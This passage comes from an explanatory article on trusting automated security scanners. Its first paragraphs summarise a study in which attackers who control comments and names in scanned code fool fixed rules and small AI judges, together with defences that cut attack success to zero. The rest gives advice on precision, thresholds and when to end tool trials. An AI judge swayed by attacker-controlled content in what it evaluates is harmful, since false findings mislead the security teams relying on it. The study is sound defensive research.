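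Such an attacker could fool nine of the software's 15 fixed rules. These were the rules whose decisions depended on information the attacker controlled. Fujiyama and Shamim used this principle to predict the outcome for 16 further rules before attacking them. They were right about 13 under their original assumptions about the attacker, and about all 16 after they allowed the attacker slightly more freedom.

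The fixed rule compared directly with AI judges was easier to fool. It typically failed when the attacker controlled about 2% of the response, while the eight judges failed at a median of 50%. The rule was also perfectly repeatable, so a consistency check based on repeated runs would have rated it above the judges. When a rule was combined with a panel of judges so that either could confirm a finding, attacks succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 6% for the panel alone.

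The best defence was to base the decision on evidence the attacker couldn't alter, or to require a second, separate sign. This reduced the attackers' success rate from 97% to zero, but the software then confirmed only 18% of the findings the original rules had confirmed. Adding a third verdict, which passes unclear cases to a person, avoided losing any findings. That person would have had to examine 97% of the manipulated cases and none of the unmanipulated ones.

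The study's eight judges were small models that anyone can download, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial ones. Most of the evidence came from one application. The labels for real flaws came from the same rules that the study shows to be unreliable. The defence also doesn't work if the scanned system itself is hostile. Even so, who controls the evidence matters for any judge. The people who wrote the 200 functions also chose the comments and names in them, but they would find it much harder to fake a crash on the evaluator's own machine.

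### Deciding before the labels exist

A security team could fairly answer that it can't wait for better evidence. *SoK*, a review from November 2026, cites the security company Mandiant's figures for how long after a patch the first known attack came. The average was 63 days in 2018–2019 but only 5 days by 2023. The estimate for 2025 is −7 days, meaning that attacks began, on average, about a week before the patch. The number of CVE records more than doubled in 2026. While a team waits months for exploitation labels, it still has to decide what to read first, and there may be no better evidence for its existing method.

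Weak evidence can also eliminate bad tools with little work. Suppose three of ten candidate tools are sound, and a check passes 95% of sound tools and 50% of poor ones. After two such independent checks, we'd expect 2.7 sound tools and 1.75 poor ones to remain, so the share of sound tools would rise from 30% to 61%.

This reply is convincing when the team has to choose something and can easily reverse the choice. It doesn't give an error rate, so it can't justify leaving code unread or letting software block packages without supervision.

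### Matching the evidence to the use

The model with 9 true alerts and 200 false ones would work very poorly for automatic blocking, because it would block about 22 harmless packages for every malicious one. It would still be very useful for deciding which packages to review first. A reviewer who started with its 209 flagged packages would find nine of the ten malicious ones, while a reviewer reading in random order would have to read about 9,000 packages to expect to find nine.

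| Use | Result of an error | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a queue that reviewers will finish | An urgent item waits longer | The ranking beats simple rules, such as length, on matched comparisons |
| Choosing items for extra review | Reviewers waste time, or a flawed item gets only routine review | The same, plus confirmed findings from a trial |
| Leaving low-scored items unread | A flaw goes out unseen | Labels on a random sample of low-scored items |
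| Holding an update until a person checks it | A harmless update arrives late | The false-alarm rate on the team's own recent updates, and enough staff to check them |
| Blocking automatically | Harmless software stops working, or an attack gets through | Both error rates at a realistic base rate, tests by people trying to evade the model, and a quick way to reverse mistakes |

The acceptable precision depends on how much harm false alarms cause and how much true alerts prevent. If each false alarm causes one unit of harm, the 9 true alerts together have to prevent more than 200 units, or about 22 each. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes this point about defences against impersonation. Calling a customer back before a large money transfer may be worthwhile even with many false alarms, but blocking routine calls at the same precision would not be.

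The paper also suggests checking only the most important decisions, where attacks are more common. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 packages come from new accounts and these include 8 of the 10 malicious ones. If the error rates stay the same, checking only this group would yield about 7 true alerts and 20 false ones, for a precision of 27%. The two malicious packages from established accounts would go unchecked.

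Different users can also set different thresholds for the same model. Montaruli and colleagues used a target false-alarm rate of 0.1% for PyPI but 10% for a company that monitored only the 1,596 packages it used. The company still got only 1.24 false alerts a day.

### When to end a trial

The team should write down its reasons for stopping before the trial starts, since people find it easy to excuse a tool that they have already installed. Any of these would be a good reason to stop using the scores for decisions:

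- A simple rule finds as many confirmed flaws in the same reading time. The team can test this by filling part of each day's queue from a ranking by length or date.
- Too few alerts are real. If the team needs at least one true alert in 20 and the first 60 are all false, the tool has probably failed. A tool that met the requirement would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.
- A random sample of unflagged items contains a serious flaw, and the team had planned to leave those items unread. One malicious package in a sample of 100 would suggest about 98 among the 9,791 unflagged packages, with a 95% interval from about 17 to 530.
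- Newly confirmed attacks get lower scores than older ones did, which may mean that attackers have adapted.
- Reviewers have started to dismiss alerts without reading them. The measured precision then reflects their habits instead of the model's accuracy.
- Nobody has time to check the samples. The trial is then producing no evidence, and the team is simply using the tool.

The team should pause when the model version changes, even if none of this has happened. It can rescore a fixed set of items and compare the results with the old ones, but it should treat the old version's error rates as out of date until it has checked them again.
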